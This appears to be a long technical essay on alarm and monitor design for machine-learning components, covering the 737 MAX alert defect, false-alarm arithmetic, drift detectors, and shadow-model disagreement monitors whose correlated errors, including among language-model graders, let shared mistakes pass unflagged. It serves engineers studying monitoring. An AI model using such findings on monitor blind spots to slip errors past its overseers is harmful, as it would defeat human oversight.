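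The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced the defect to a fix for a misleading alert. In May 2015 Boeing told its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, that the disagreement alert could appear when a sensor's data were invalid and the comparison was meaningless. Collins changed the software so that the alert would appear only when a separate angle-of-attack dial, an optional extra, was on display. This disabled the alert on every aircraft without the dial. Boeing checked that the original problem was gone and accepted the change.

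A test that fed two different sensor readings to an aircraft without the dial would have exposed the mistake. ISA-18.2 includes a management-of-change stage for modifications like this one, because a change that removes a false alarm can remove real ones too. Boeing found the defect in August 2017 and postponed the repair until 2020. In October 2017, one employee argued for a bulletin to tell pilots that the alert might be missing. A colleague preferred a lesser notice, partly because pilots had no specific procedure for an inoperative alert. Boeing sent neither, and its manuals still described the alert as part of the aircraft.

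Boeing admitted in *737 MAX Updates* that the alert was "not activated as intended" but denied that safe operation required it. Boeing also told the committee that it had never designed the alert to prompt a specific crew action. The alert was therefore not an alarm as ISA-18.2 defines the term. It could still have helped with diagnosis. A different crew had experienced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. That crew's captain told an engineer about disagreements in airspeed and altitude and about a pressure warning light. A working alert could have directed attention to the angle-of-attack sensors before the next crew took off. Indonesian investigators concluded that the alert's absence reduced the accident crew's awareness of the situation.

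### Too many alerts from one sensor

Although the disagreement alert was missing, the accident crews received several others. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how one false reading set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts for disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. The Ethiopian crew also received a general caution. On the Lion Air flight, the automatic nose-down commands came more than 20 times in six minutes. Each alert indicated a consequence of the faulty sensor, but none identified it as the source.

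Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an MCAS failure in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the nose-down movement. It did not simulate the false sensor reading, so the pilots faced none of the accompanying alerts. Boeing assumed that crews would quickly recognize the problem and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, the tail surface that controls pitch. The crews on both accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight did not respond that way. The NTSB concluded that the accident crews lacked the tools to identify the most effective response, and it recommended diagnostic systems that direct pilots to the highest-priority action.

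Engineers could make the same mistake when they test an alarm on a learned component. At the distillation column, they might enter a false purity estimate and check whether the operator notices the resulting alarm on an otherwise normal screen. A better test would simulate the feed that contains cyclohexane and let the purity controller act on the wrong estimate. The operator would then see the changes in temperature and flow, and any alarms they caused, at the same time as the alarm for the model.

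### Failures that nobody reported or counted

Investigators can study only the failures they learn about. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NTSB found that Ford's remote data collection did not transmit direct evidence of a crash, such as airbag deployment. Manufacturers also differed in how many incidents they reported and in their sources of information. NTSB concluded that the federal data on such crashes are probably incomplete.

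Failures that do no harm are even harder to count. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told the NTSB that they had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. There is no count of how often the system mislabelled such a person without consequence, how often an operator intervened in time, or how often the one-second delay prevented a needless emergency stop. An engineer would need those figures to estimate how many false alarms a check on changing labels would produce, and to judge whether the braking delay prevented more harm than it caused.

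## How a monitor's error rate becomes an operator's workload

Nobody knows how many needless alarms a check on changing labels would have raised in Uber's cars. For a new monitor, engineers can estimate the number from three quantities. The error prevalence, *p*, is the share of outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is then:

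PPV = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The fraction of flagged outputs that are wrong equals the share of all outputs that are both wrong and flagged, divided by the share of all outputs that are flagged, including correct ones flagged by mistake.

Suppose the purity model at the distillation column makes an estimate every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, and one in 10,000 is wrong. A monitor flags 95% of the wrong estimates and 1% of the correct ones, and raises an alarm at every flag.

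- Real alarms: 8,640 × 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.8 a day
- False alarms: 8,640 × 0.9999 × 0.01 = 86 a day
- PPV: 0.8 / (0.8 + 86) = 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 alarms are false, even though the monitor is correct about 99% of the time. Detecting every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real (the PPV) to only 1.0%, while halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it.

The PPV also depends on how often the model is wrong, which is independent of the monitor. The detection rate is 95% throughout the table.

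| Share of outputs that are wrong | PPV if the monitor flags 1% of correct outputs | PPV if it flags 1 in 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |

Improving a model therefore makes a larger share of its monitor's alarms false. If retraining cut the model's errors from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, the PPV, or the share of alarms that are correct, would fall from 0.9% to 0.1% with no change to the monitor. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners tell owners of critical infrastructure to compare expected false positives with the base rate of true ones, which amounts to the same calculation.

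### The alarm budget

The 86 false alarms from this one monitor would use up 60% of the standards' acceptable load of 144 alarms a day for one operator. Twenty such monitors would produce 1,728 false alarms a day, six times the manageable maximum of 288 and four times the 432 at which Emerson, a maker of control systems, says a plant should act.

The limit of one alarm every ten minutes is based on estimated handling time. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover. A false alarm may take less time, but 1,728 a day at one minute each would still take 28.8 hours. exida's *Evaluating Alarm System Performance in a Multi Operator Control Room* describes a company that rates 10% of an operator's time spent on alarms as good and 4% as excellent.

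Engineers can also start from the acceptable alarm load and calculate the false-alarm rate each monitor must meet. Suppose a site allows its learned components a tenth of that load, or 14.4 false alarms a day. Twenty components together make 172,800 estimates a day, so each monitor may flag only one correct estimate in 12,000, a rate 120 times lower than 1%.

Raising a monitor's threshold is the simplest way to reach that rate, but the monitor then misses more errors. If its scores for correct and wrong estimates follow two bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold from a 1% false-alarm rate to one in 12,000 lowers the detection rate from 95% to about 58%. The PPV would be about 41%, not the 53% in the table. The twenty monitors would miss about seven errors a day, up from fewer than one. Real scores may separate better or worse, so engineers need to remeasure the detection rate at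 the threshold they intend to use.

### Rates per output, per run and per day

A monitor that flags one correct estimate in 12,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 51% of days. If false flags are independent and each correct output has probability *f* of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag among *n* correct outputs is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, which grows quickly with *n*.

Robotics researchers often count false alarms per run, or episode, meaning one attempt at a task. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sets its threshold so that a small, fixed share of successful runs produces a false alarm. If that share were 5% and a run had 300 steps, the rate per step would be about one in 5,850. An engineer who mistook the 5% for a rate per step would expect a false alarm in virtually every run. The unit also matters when engineers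 decide whether an alarm is worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates that, in one test, resetting a robot after an alarm is worthwhile only if fewer than 1.01% of successful runs set off a false alarm. The actual figure was 7.25%.

The PPV also depends on whether alarms or events are counted. The worked example treated each wrong estimate as a separate event, but the cyclohexane at the column would make every estimate wrong for hours. Suppose each such episode lasts an hour, or 360 estimates. A prevalence of one in 10,000 then means one episode every 417 days. In that time the monitor would raise about 36,000 false alarms, and some 342 real ones within a single hour. The PPV per alarm would still be 0.9%, but all the real alarms would come from one event. An operator who investigated alarms one at a time could work for months without finding a real error.

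### Waiting for several flags in a row

An on-delay, such as raising an alarm only after three flags in a row, could remove most of these false alarms. If flags on correct estimates are independent, the chance that three given correct estimates are all flagged is 0.01³, or one in a million. The column would then get a false alarm about once every four months instead of 86 times a day, and twenty components would together produce one about every six days.

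The delay does little harm when an error lasts, because the monitor would still raise the alarm in about 33 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds without the delay. But the rule misses nearly all wrong estimates that occur singly. In *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, Adnan, Izadi and Chen used Markov processes to calculate how much deadbands and delays slow detection, and proposed a way to balance slower detection against false and missed alarms.

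Successive flags are rarely independent, because whatever makes one correct estimate look wrong, such as a noisy sensor or an unusual but harmless feed, is usually still there ten seconds later. In the table, the share of flagged estimates stays at 1%, but the chance that one false flag follows another varies. A cluster is an unbroken series of flags.

| Chance that the next estimate is also flagged | Clusters per day | Alarms per day after three flags in a row | Clusters removed by the delay |
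|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 86 | 0.009 | 99.99% |
| 50% | 43 | 11 | 75% |
| 90% | 9 | 7 | 19% |

At 50%, the column gets more than 1,000 times as many false alarms as the independent calculation predicts. At 90%, the delay has little effect. There are fewer alarms than at 50% only because the flags fall into fewer, longer clusters.

Hospital data suggest that correlation between successive readings matters in practice. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive care study in which a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay cut all alarms by 67%. A five-second delay would have removed 49% of the 316,688 alarms in a year of trauma care. If successive readings had been independent, delays this long should have removed nearly all the false alarms. Patient monitors differ from plant models,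 but these smaller reductions are a good reason to test a delay on recorded data before relying on it.

### Slow degradation

A model that gets worse gradually produces a different pattern. Suppose the purity model's estimate drifts upwards by 0.01 percentage points a day. A disagreement monitor compares the estimate with the online analyser's reading and flags any difference over 0.5 points. Random noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

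At first the monitor flags 1.2% of comparisons, all because of noise. After ten days it flags 2.4%, after 25 days 11%, and after 50 days half of them. An operator can't tell from a single flag whether drift or noise caused it. An operator who investigates the early flags will find only a small discrepancy, and may reasonably conclude that the monitor is too sensitive.

Averaging reveals the drift much sooner. The mean of 100 independent differences has a standard deviation of 0.02 points, so the shift of 0.1 points after ten days would stand out. A cumulative-sum test similarly adds up successive differences after subtracting a small allowance, so noise largely cancels out while a persistent bias accumulates. Correlated noise weakens both methods, because 100 correlated readings contain less information than 100 independent ones.

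A detector that compares each day with the day before would measure a change of only 0.01 points, however far the model had drifted in total. Comparing each day with a fixed reference would show the total drift, but may also detect harmless seasonal changes.

### Drift detectors and repeated tests

Many companies monitor their models with drift detectors, which compare recent data with a reference sample and report when the two differ. Some detectors use only the model's inputs. Others track the model's errors, which requires knowing the right answers.

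A detector based on a statistical test usually has a false-alarm rate for each test, often 5%. A test run once a day at that rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. If the detector tests 14 independent inputs separately, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 51% a day. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, here 14, which brings the daily chance back to about 5% but makes small changes harder to detect. This corrects for the number of inputs but not for repeating the tests every day, so there would still be false alarms on about 18 days a year.

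Singh (2026) measured false alarms under daily monitoring in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, a study presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference. Singh used Adult Income, a public set of census records with 14 input features, and simulated 30 days without drift by drawing a random batch of records each day. The simulation was repeated with five random seeds. In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the records over ten days.

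The study compared five detectors:

- The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature's values into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of one feature at a time.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the features together.
- Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones and raises an alarm if it succeeds too often.

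The first four columns of figures show the average number of days out of 30 with a false alarm. The last two show the share of drift days on which the detector raised an alarm when there are 200 records a day.

| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | Ages raised by 5 years | Ages raised by 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
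| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

PSI raised a false alarm every day with 50 records and almost never with 250 or more. PSI is the sum over the bins of (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*), where *a* is the share of new records in a bin and *e* the share in the reference. Chance differences make this sum positive even without drift. With ten bins and a large reference, its average is then roughly 9 divided by the number of new records, or 0.18 for 50 records. The alarm limit was 0.2, a common industry setting, so a slightly larger chance difference in any feature was enough to trigger the alarm.

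The low figures for KS, LSDD and MMD are less convincing. A single test at 5% should give about 1.5 false-alarm days in 30, and 14 uncorrected KS tests about 15, but none of the three detectors averaged more than 0.6 days. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, yet the tables show identical counts with and without it. The software may have applied a correction in both cases, or the daily batches, drawn from the same data as the reference, may have resembled it too closely. Either would make these detectors appear to raise fewer false alarms than they would in a plant.

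Singh's detectors ran only once a day. The purity model produces 50 estimates in just over eight minutes, so a PSI check on every new batch of 50 could raise 173 false alarms a day. With batches of 200, it would raise about two a day at the false-alarm rate in the table. Estimates made ten seconds apart resemble each other, so the real figures would probably be higher.

Detectors that check every output can raise false alarms within hours. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) ran eight detectors, seven of them standard ones with default settings, on 10,000 simulated data streams. Each stream had 2,500 outputs before any drift began, which is less than seven hours of operation at one output every ten seconds. Page-Hinkley, a form of cumulative-sum test, raised a false alarm in 99.6% of the streams, and KSWIN, which applies the KS test to a moving window, did so in 97.1%. The rate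 was 9.2% for DDM, which detects a rise in the error rate. ADWIN, which compares older and newer data in a window of adjustable length, had the lowest rate, at 0.9%.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) also tested DDM with default settings and found false alarms in 80% of runs without drift. Those runs had 20,000 outputs and came from different data. Longer runs give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm, so a rate per run means little without the run length.

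### Limiting false alarms over an unlimited run

A monitor in a plant has no fixed end date, so its designers need a measure of false alarms that does not depend on how long it runs. *E-detectors* (2022) uses one such measure, the average run length, which is the mean time to a false alarm. The budget of one false alarm per 12,000 estimates corresponds to an average run length of 12,000 estimates, or about 33 hours for each component.

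A detector with a long average run length can still raise a false alarm early. A detector that raises its first false alarm at either its first output or its 24,000th, with equal probability, has an average run length of about 12,000. If twenty such detectors started together, about ten would raise a false alarm within ten seconds. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by a given time. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) provides a detector with guarantees on both the average run length and this chance. For a threshold of *A*, the average run length is at least *A*, and the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* outputs is at most *m*/*A*. If *A* is 12,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first hour is at most 3%.

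Other sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. They work like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. The test starts with a stake of 1. If nothing has changed, the model's next error is equally likely to be above or below the median of its past errors. A fair bet might multiply the stake by 1.5 if the error is above the median and by 0.5 if it is below, so on average the stake stays at 1.

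By Ville's inequality (1939), a stake that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a chance of α of ever reaching 1/α. A test that raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the model gets worse and 80% of its errors are above the old median, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 16 outputs. The 5% limit covers only the first alarm and starts afresh each time engineers restart the test, unless they use a stricter limit after each restart, as Oda recommends.

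Farran's detector, PITMonitor, uses a more elaborate version of these bets. It raised false alarms in 3.8% of the simulated streams, within its 5% limit. ADWIN did better in this test, but has no such limit for a stream of unlimited length. After an abrupt change, PITMonitor needed 77 outputs on average to raise an alarm and ADWIN needed 27. When the change began in a small part of the data and spread, PITMonitor needed 1,919 and ADWIN 115.

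PITMonitor needs the right answer for each output it checks. If the column's laboratory measures four samples a day, checking 77 outputs would take about 19 days, and checking 1,919 would take more than a year.

The limit on false alarms also depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that the order of the data carries no information. Plant data usually violate it, because high readings tend to follow other high readings. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a betting monitor on models that forecast electricity use, traffic, weather and other series. With a 5% limit, about seven of 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial data that met the assumption, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs.

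Some of the real series may have changed during the test, so some of the alarms may have been correct. Han and Qu therefore ran the complete system on artificial data that contained no drift, and it raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs. Detectors designed to control the average run length also failed on the real series. They raised a median of 320 alarms per run, while theory predicted about five or fewer. In *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), a detector adjusted for correlation over time still raised alarms on four of five series. A mathematical limit therefore can't replace running the complete monitor on a long record of normal operation and counting its alarms.

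### Unknown error rates and harmless drift

The formula for the PPV is exact, but the error prevalence it requires is usually unknown. The plant takes four laboratory samples a day, or 1,460 a year. If the model matched every one, engineers could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one estimate in 490 is wrong. The PPV of the monitor in the worked example could then be anywhere from zero to 16%. To show that fewer than one estimate in 10,000 is wrong, engineers would need about 30,000 samples without an error, which would take more than 20 years to collect. These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors come in long episodes, a year of samples provides less information than 1,460 independent ones would.

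The prevalence of failures changes over time. If a new data feed raises it from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 0.9% to 49%. By then, operators may have learned to ignore the alarm.

Measuring drift is a poor substitute for counting errors. In simulations by Oda, an input-only detector missed every change in the rule that links inputs to correct answers. Detectors that track errors raised unnecessary alarms when only the inputs had changed. Retraining the model after these alarms used 2,000 correct answers and raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896. At four samples a day, the laboratory would need 500 days to supply that many answers. Retraining was well worthwhile when the rule itself changed, and in one test it raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862.

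*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when it has enough evidence that the model's average error since the start exceeds its normal level by more than a set tolerance. A second model supplies provisional answers for most outputs, and the monitor uses a few correct answers to remove the bias this introduces. In an image-recognition test, the average error passed the tolerance at step 600 and the alarm came at about step 760. A version that used only the correct answers raised its alarm at about step 800, and a method that used none raised no alarm during the test. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so a stricter limit would have meant a longer delay.

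Because the monitor averages errors from the start, it also reacts more slowly the longer a model has worked well. If the error rate jumps by ten percentage points after 1,000 good steps, the average needs another 1,000 steps to rise by five points. In the image test, the monitor used one correct answer per step, so the column's laboratory would need 40 days to supply the answers for the 160 steps between harm and alarm.

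## Testing shadow models and disagreement monitors on recorded data

Monitors that track a model's errors need correct answers, and the column's laboratory supplies only four a day. A disagreement monitor can run continuously without the laboratory because it compares each estimate with a second one from a shadow model. The shadow model may also be wrong, and engineers can find out how often by running both models on recorded cases with known answers. This test counts caught errors, missed errors and false alarms, but it doesn't show how an operator would have responded to them.

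### How a monitor compares two answers

While the live output goes to the operator or the controller, a program compares it with the shadow model's output.

If the outputs are classes, such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", the program can raise an alarm whenever the labels differ. With several shadow models, it can count how many agree with the live label and raise an alarm when the count is too low.

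Two numerical outputs rarely match exactly, so the program compares their difference with a limit. Knight and Leveson describe such a system on the Airbus A310 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Two programs on separate processors calculated the positions of the wing's slats and flaps. If their results differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a preset delay and backup procedures took over. This is a disagreement monitor with an on-delay, although its response is automatic. Swedish State Railways also used two programs to control signals, and turned the lights red if the results differed.

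Two correct programs can also give slightly different results because they do the arithmetic in a different order. Researchers in an earlier experiment had found that such differences looked like failures, so Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers to a limited precision.

Text is the hardest kind of output to compare. If each answer ends in a number or a choice, the program can compare just that part. Otherwise engineers can ask a third model whether the two answers mean the same thing, but that model will also make errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models to grade other models and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

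When the models output numbers, engineers can set a threshold by recording the difference between the two models' estimates over a long period of normal operation and choosing a limit that only the permitted share of differences exceeds. If the permitted rate is one false alarm in 12,000 estimates, a day's 8,640 estimates are too few to set the limit, while a year's 3.15 million would include about 263 differences above it. Engineers then need a separate set of known errors to see how many exceed the limit. If they choose and test the limit on the same records, the monitor will probably look better than it is.

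### What a difference means

The shadow model may be a candidate to replace the live model. A difference between the two then means the candidate has either corrected an error or introduced one. For example, engineers might retrain the purity model on records that include cyclohexane. With the new feed, the candidate shows 98.0% while the live model shows 99.5%, and the candidate is right. With the old feed, a difference might mean the candidate is wrong. Until engineers know which model to trust in which conditions, the comparison is better suited to an alert for engineers than an alarm for the operator.

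A simpler reference model, such as a formula with a few inputs, is usually less accurate than the live model. Many differences between their outputs only reflect effects that the formula leaves out, so engineers have to set a wide limit on disagreement, and the monitor catches only large errors. The advantage is that engineers understand the formula and can say where it fails. However, a simple formula can still make the same errors as the live model. For example, one that calculates purity from temperature also assumes that the column contains only benzene and toluene.

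An older version of the live model is most useful just after an update. If the two versions suddenly differ on familiar inputs, the update or its installation has changed something. The comparison of Claude with a reference copy, suggested earlier, works this way. But comparing the two versions is unlikely to reveal a change in the plant that is new to both, such as the cyclohexane.

### Five networks and a haemorrhage detector

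*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed test of the Ensembled Monitoring Model on recorded radiology data. The model was built at Stanford to check a commercial program that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a head CT scan shows bleeding inside the skull. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared the program, but its maker does not disclose its structure or training data.

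The monitor consists of five neural networks that do the same job as the commercial detector. It counts how many of them agree with the detector. The networks have different designs and the team trained each one separately, but all on the same public collection of 18,370 scans. The team then tested them on 2,919 scans from its own institution, of which 1,315 showed a haemorrhage.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
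|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The detector was wrong on 592 scans, and on 138 of these (23%) all five networks agreed with it. Most of the 138 showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled blood. The detector had missed a haemorrhage in 117 of them. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

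An alarm at any disagreement would have caught the other 77% of errors, but it would also have sounded on 36% of the scans the detector got right. The team instead had the monitor recommend a closer look only when at least three of the five networks disagreed with a report of haemorrhage, or all five disagreed with a report of none. Radiologists helped choose these limits from the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement, apparently on the same scans, so the results may somewhat overstate the monitor's performance.

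Haemorrhages also appeared in 45% of the test scans, compared with about 17% of scans in practice at the institution. The team therefore resampled the test scans to simulate settings where 30%, 15% and 5% of scans had haemorrhages.

| Detector's output | Prevalence | False-alarm rate | Relative gain in accuracy | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 30% | 0.89% | 4.7% | 49% |
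| Haemorrhage | 15% | 0.45% | 11% | 69% |
| Haemorrhage | 5% | 0.14% | 38% | 89% |
| No haemorrhage | 30% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 68% |
| No haemorrhage | 15% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 47% |
| No haemorrhage | 5% | 1.4% | 0.41% | 21% |

The gain is relative to the detector's accuracy on outputs of the same kind. At 5% prevalence, for example, about 46% of its positive outputs are correct, and a gain of 38% raises this to 63%. Fang and colleagues assumed that a radiologist would review every flagged scan and always reach the right answer, but no radiologist reviewed the flagged scans in the test.

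The last column is calculated from the other figures, treating the false-alarm rates as shares of all scans, not of correct outputs. Resampling changes only the mix of scans, so the monitor should flag the same share of correct positive outputs at each prevalence. The published rates fit that only if they refer to all scans.

Lower prevalence makes alarms about the detector's positive outputs more reliable and alarms about its negative outputs less reliable. When haemorrhages are rare, many of the positive outputs are wrong, so an alarm about one is usually justified. The negative outputs are nearly always right, so most alarms about them are false, as with the column.

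The preprint's text says that for negative outputs at 15% and 5% prevalence, the burden of false alarms did not exceed the gain in accuracy, but its figures contradict this. At 15% the two are almost equal, and at 5% the false-alarm rate is more than three times the gain. The chart's caption says the balance was favourable only at 30%, which fits the numbers better. Comparing these percentages is of limited use, because they have different denominators and a missed haemorrhage is much worse than an unnecessary second look. Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* reports that the study later appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

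By the same calculation, the detector would miss about 20 of the 50 haemorrhages in a set of 1,000 scans. The monitor would catch four of those 20 and raise 14 false alarms on scans the detector had correctly called negative. In about four others, all five networks would agree with the detector, so no setting would raise an alarm. In the remaining 12, some networks would disagree, but the monitor raises an alarm only when all five do. Lowering the limit to a single disagreement would catch those 12 too, but with about 410 false alarms.

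Adding networks helped until there were about four or five, and the benefit of more training scans levelled off at around 10,000. Results were similar for another detector, an open-source program that had been runner-up in a public competition. Fang and colleagues also suggest tracking the level of agreement over days or months to reveal gradual changes in the detector.

### When both models make the same error

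The unanimous wrong answers are common-mode errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and only the first term remains. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models give the same answer, so a disagreement monitor misses every error they share.

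Suppose the live model is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and its shadow on 10%. The table gives the monitor's performance for several correlations between the two models' errors. The highest, 0.69, is the maximum possible with these error rates.

| Correlation between errors | Live errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 32% |
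| 0.26 | 56% | 8% | 26% |
| 0.36 | 43% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.69 | 0% | 5% | 0% |

A false alarm occurs whenever the shadow model is wrong and the live model is right. About two-thirds of alarms are false even when the two models' errors are independent.

For years, engineers hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program, part of a hypothetical anti-missile system, from the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

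Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of these. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 inputs with multiple failures. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations higher.

Many of the shared faults were errors in geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson thought the cause was misunderstood mathematics rather than an unclear specification. In their preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities.

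Supporters of the technique criticized the experiment, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some had misdescribed it. The researchers had tested one problem and concluded only that calculations based on independence could overstate the benefit of multiple versions, without saying that multiple versions were useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all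 three, which can be larger than necessary.

Ron and colleagues also combined the programs in every possible group of three and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. Much of the gain came from overruling one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs. In each of the three programming languages, 419 was also the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed together.

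In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues studied 224 smaller programming problems with twelve language models. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs came from a single model, that share fell below 30%.

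If two programs fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, a disagreement monitor would still raise an alarm. The number of shared failures is therefore an upper limit on the number of errors the monitor would miss. To find the actual number, researchers have to check whether the wrong answers match.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used existing answers from hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistake. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In another collection, of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, reports that models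 that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

In Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their designs and makers differed. Some overlap is expected, because accurate models get the easy questions right and make their errors on the hard ones. Still, replacing a shadow model with a more accurate one may mean missing a larger share of the live model's errors.

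Choosing a different supplier may therefore help less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models of widely varying sizes on true and false statements. They compared the models' answers and trained simple classifiers to judge from each model's internal signals whether a statement was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false statements that both accepted as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. This share depended about as much on the individual error rates as on the correlation.

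*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a larger difference between groups of models. When judging which of two answers was better, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. The correlation between leading models and models with downloadable weights was only 0.07, but the downloadable models were less accurate, which affects the false alarm rate.

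Suppose a live model is wrong 5% of the time on yes-or-no questions. An equally accurate shadow whose errors have a correlation of 0.42 with the live model's would catch 55% of the errors and flag 3% of the correct outputs. A shadow that is wrong 20% of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.07, would catch 68% and flag 19%, giving the operator nearly seven times as many false alarms. The weaker model may be the better choice for an engineer who reviews differences offline, but it probably isn't for an operator who can handle only a limited number of alarms.

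Adding more models soon brings little new information. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The effective number of independent models is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, the effective number cannot exceed 2.6, no matter how many models are added.

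All nine models were wrong on 51 of Kohli's questions. On 22 of these their answers differed, which a disagreement monitor would have detected. On the other 29 they all gave the same wrong answer. The models were unanimous on 319 questions in total, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. An engineer who assumed that the models' errors were independent would have expected almost no unanimous wrong answers.

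Models agree on wrong answers less often in some subjects than in others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that all four models on a panel agreed on a wrong answer for six of 198 advanced science questions and for none of 530 mathematics problems. Close inspection confirmed four of the six as shared errors. In each, the models relied on the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting an energy per mole. This resembles the purity models' shared assumption that the feed contains only two liquids.

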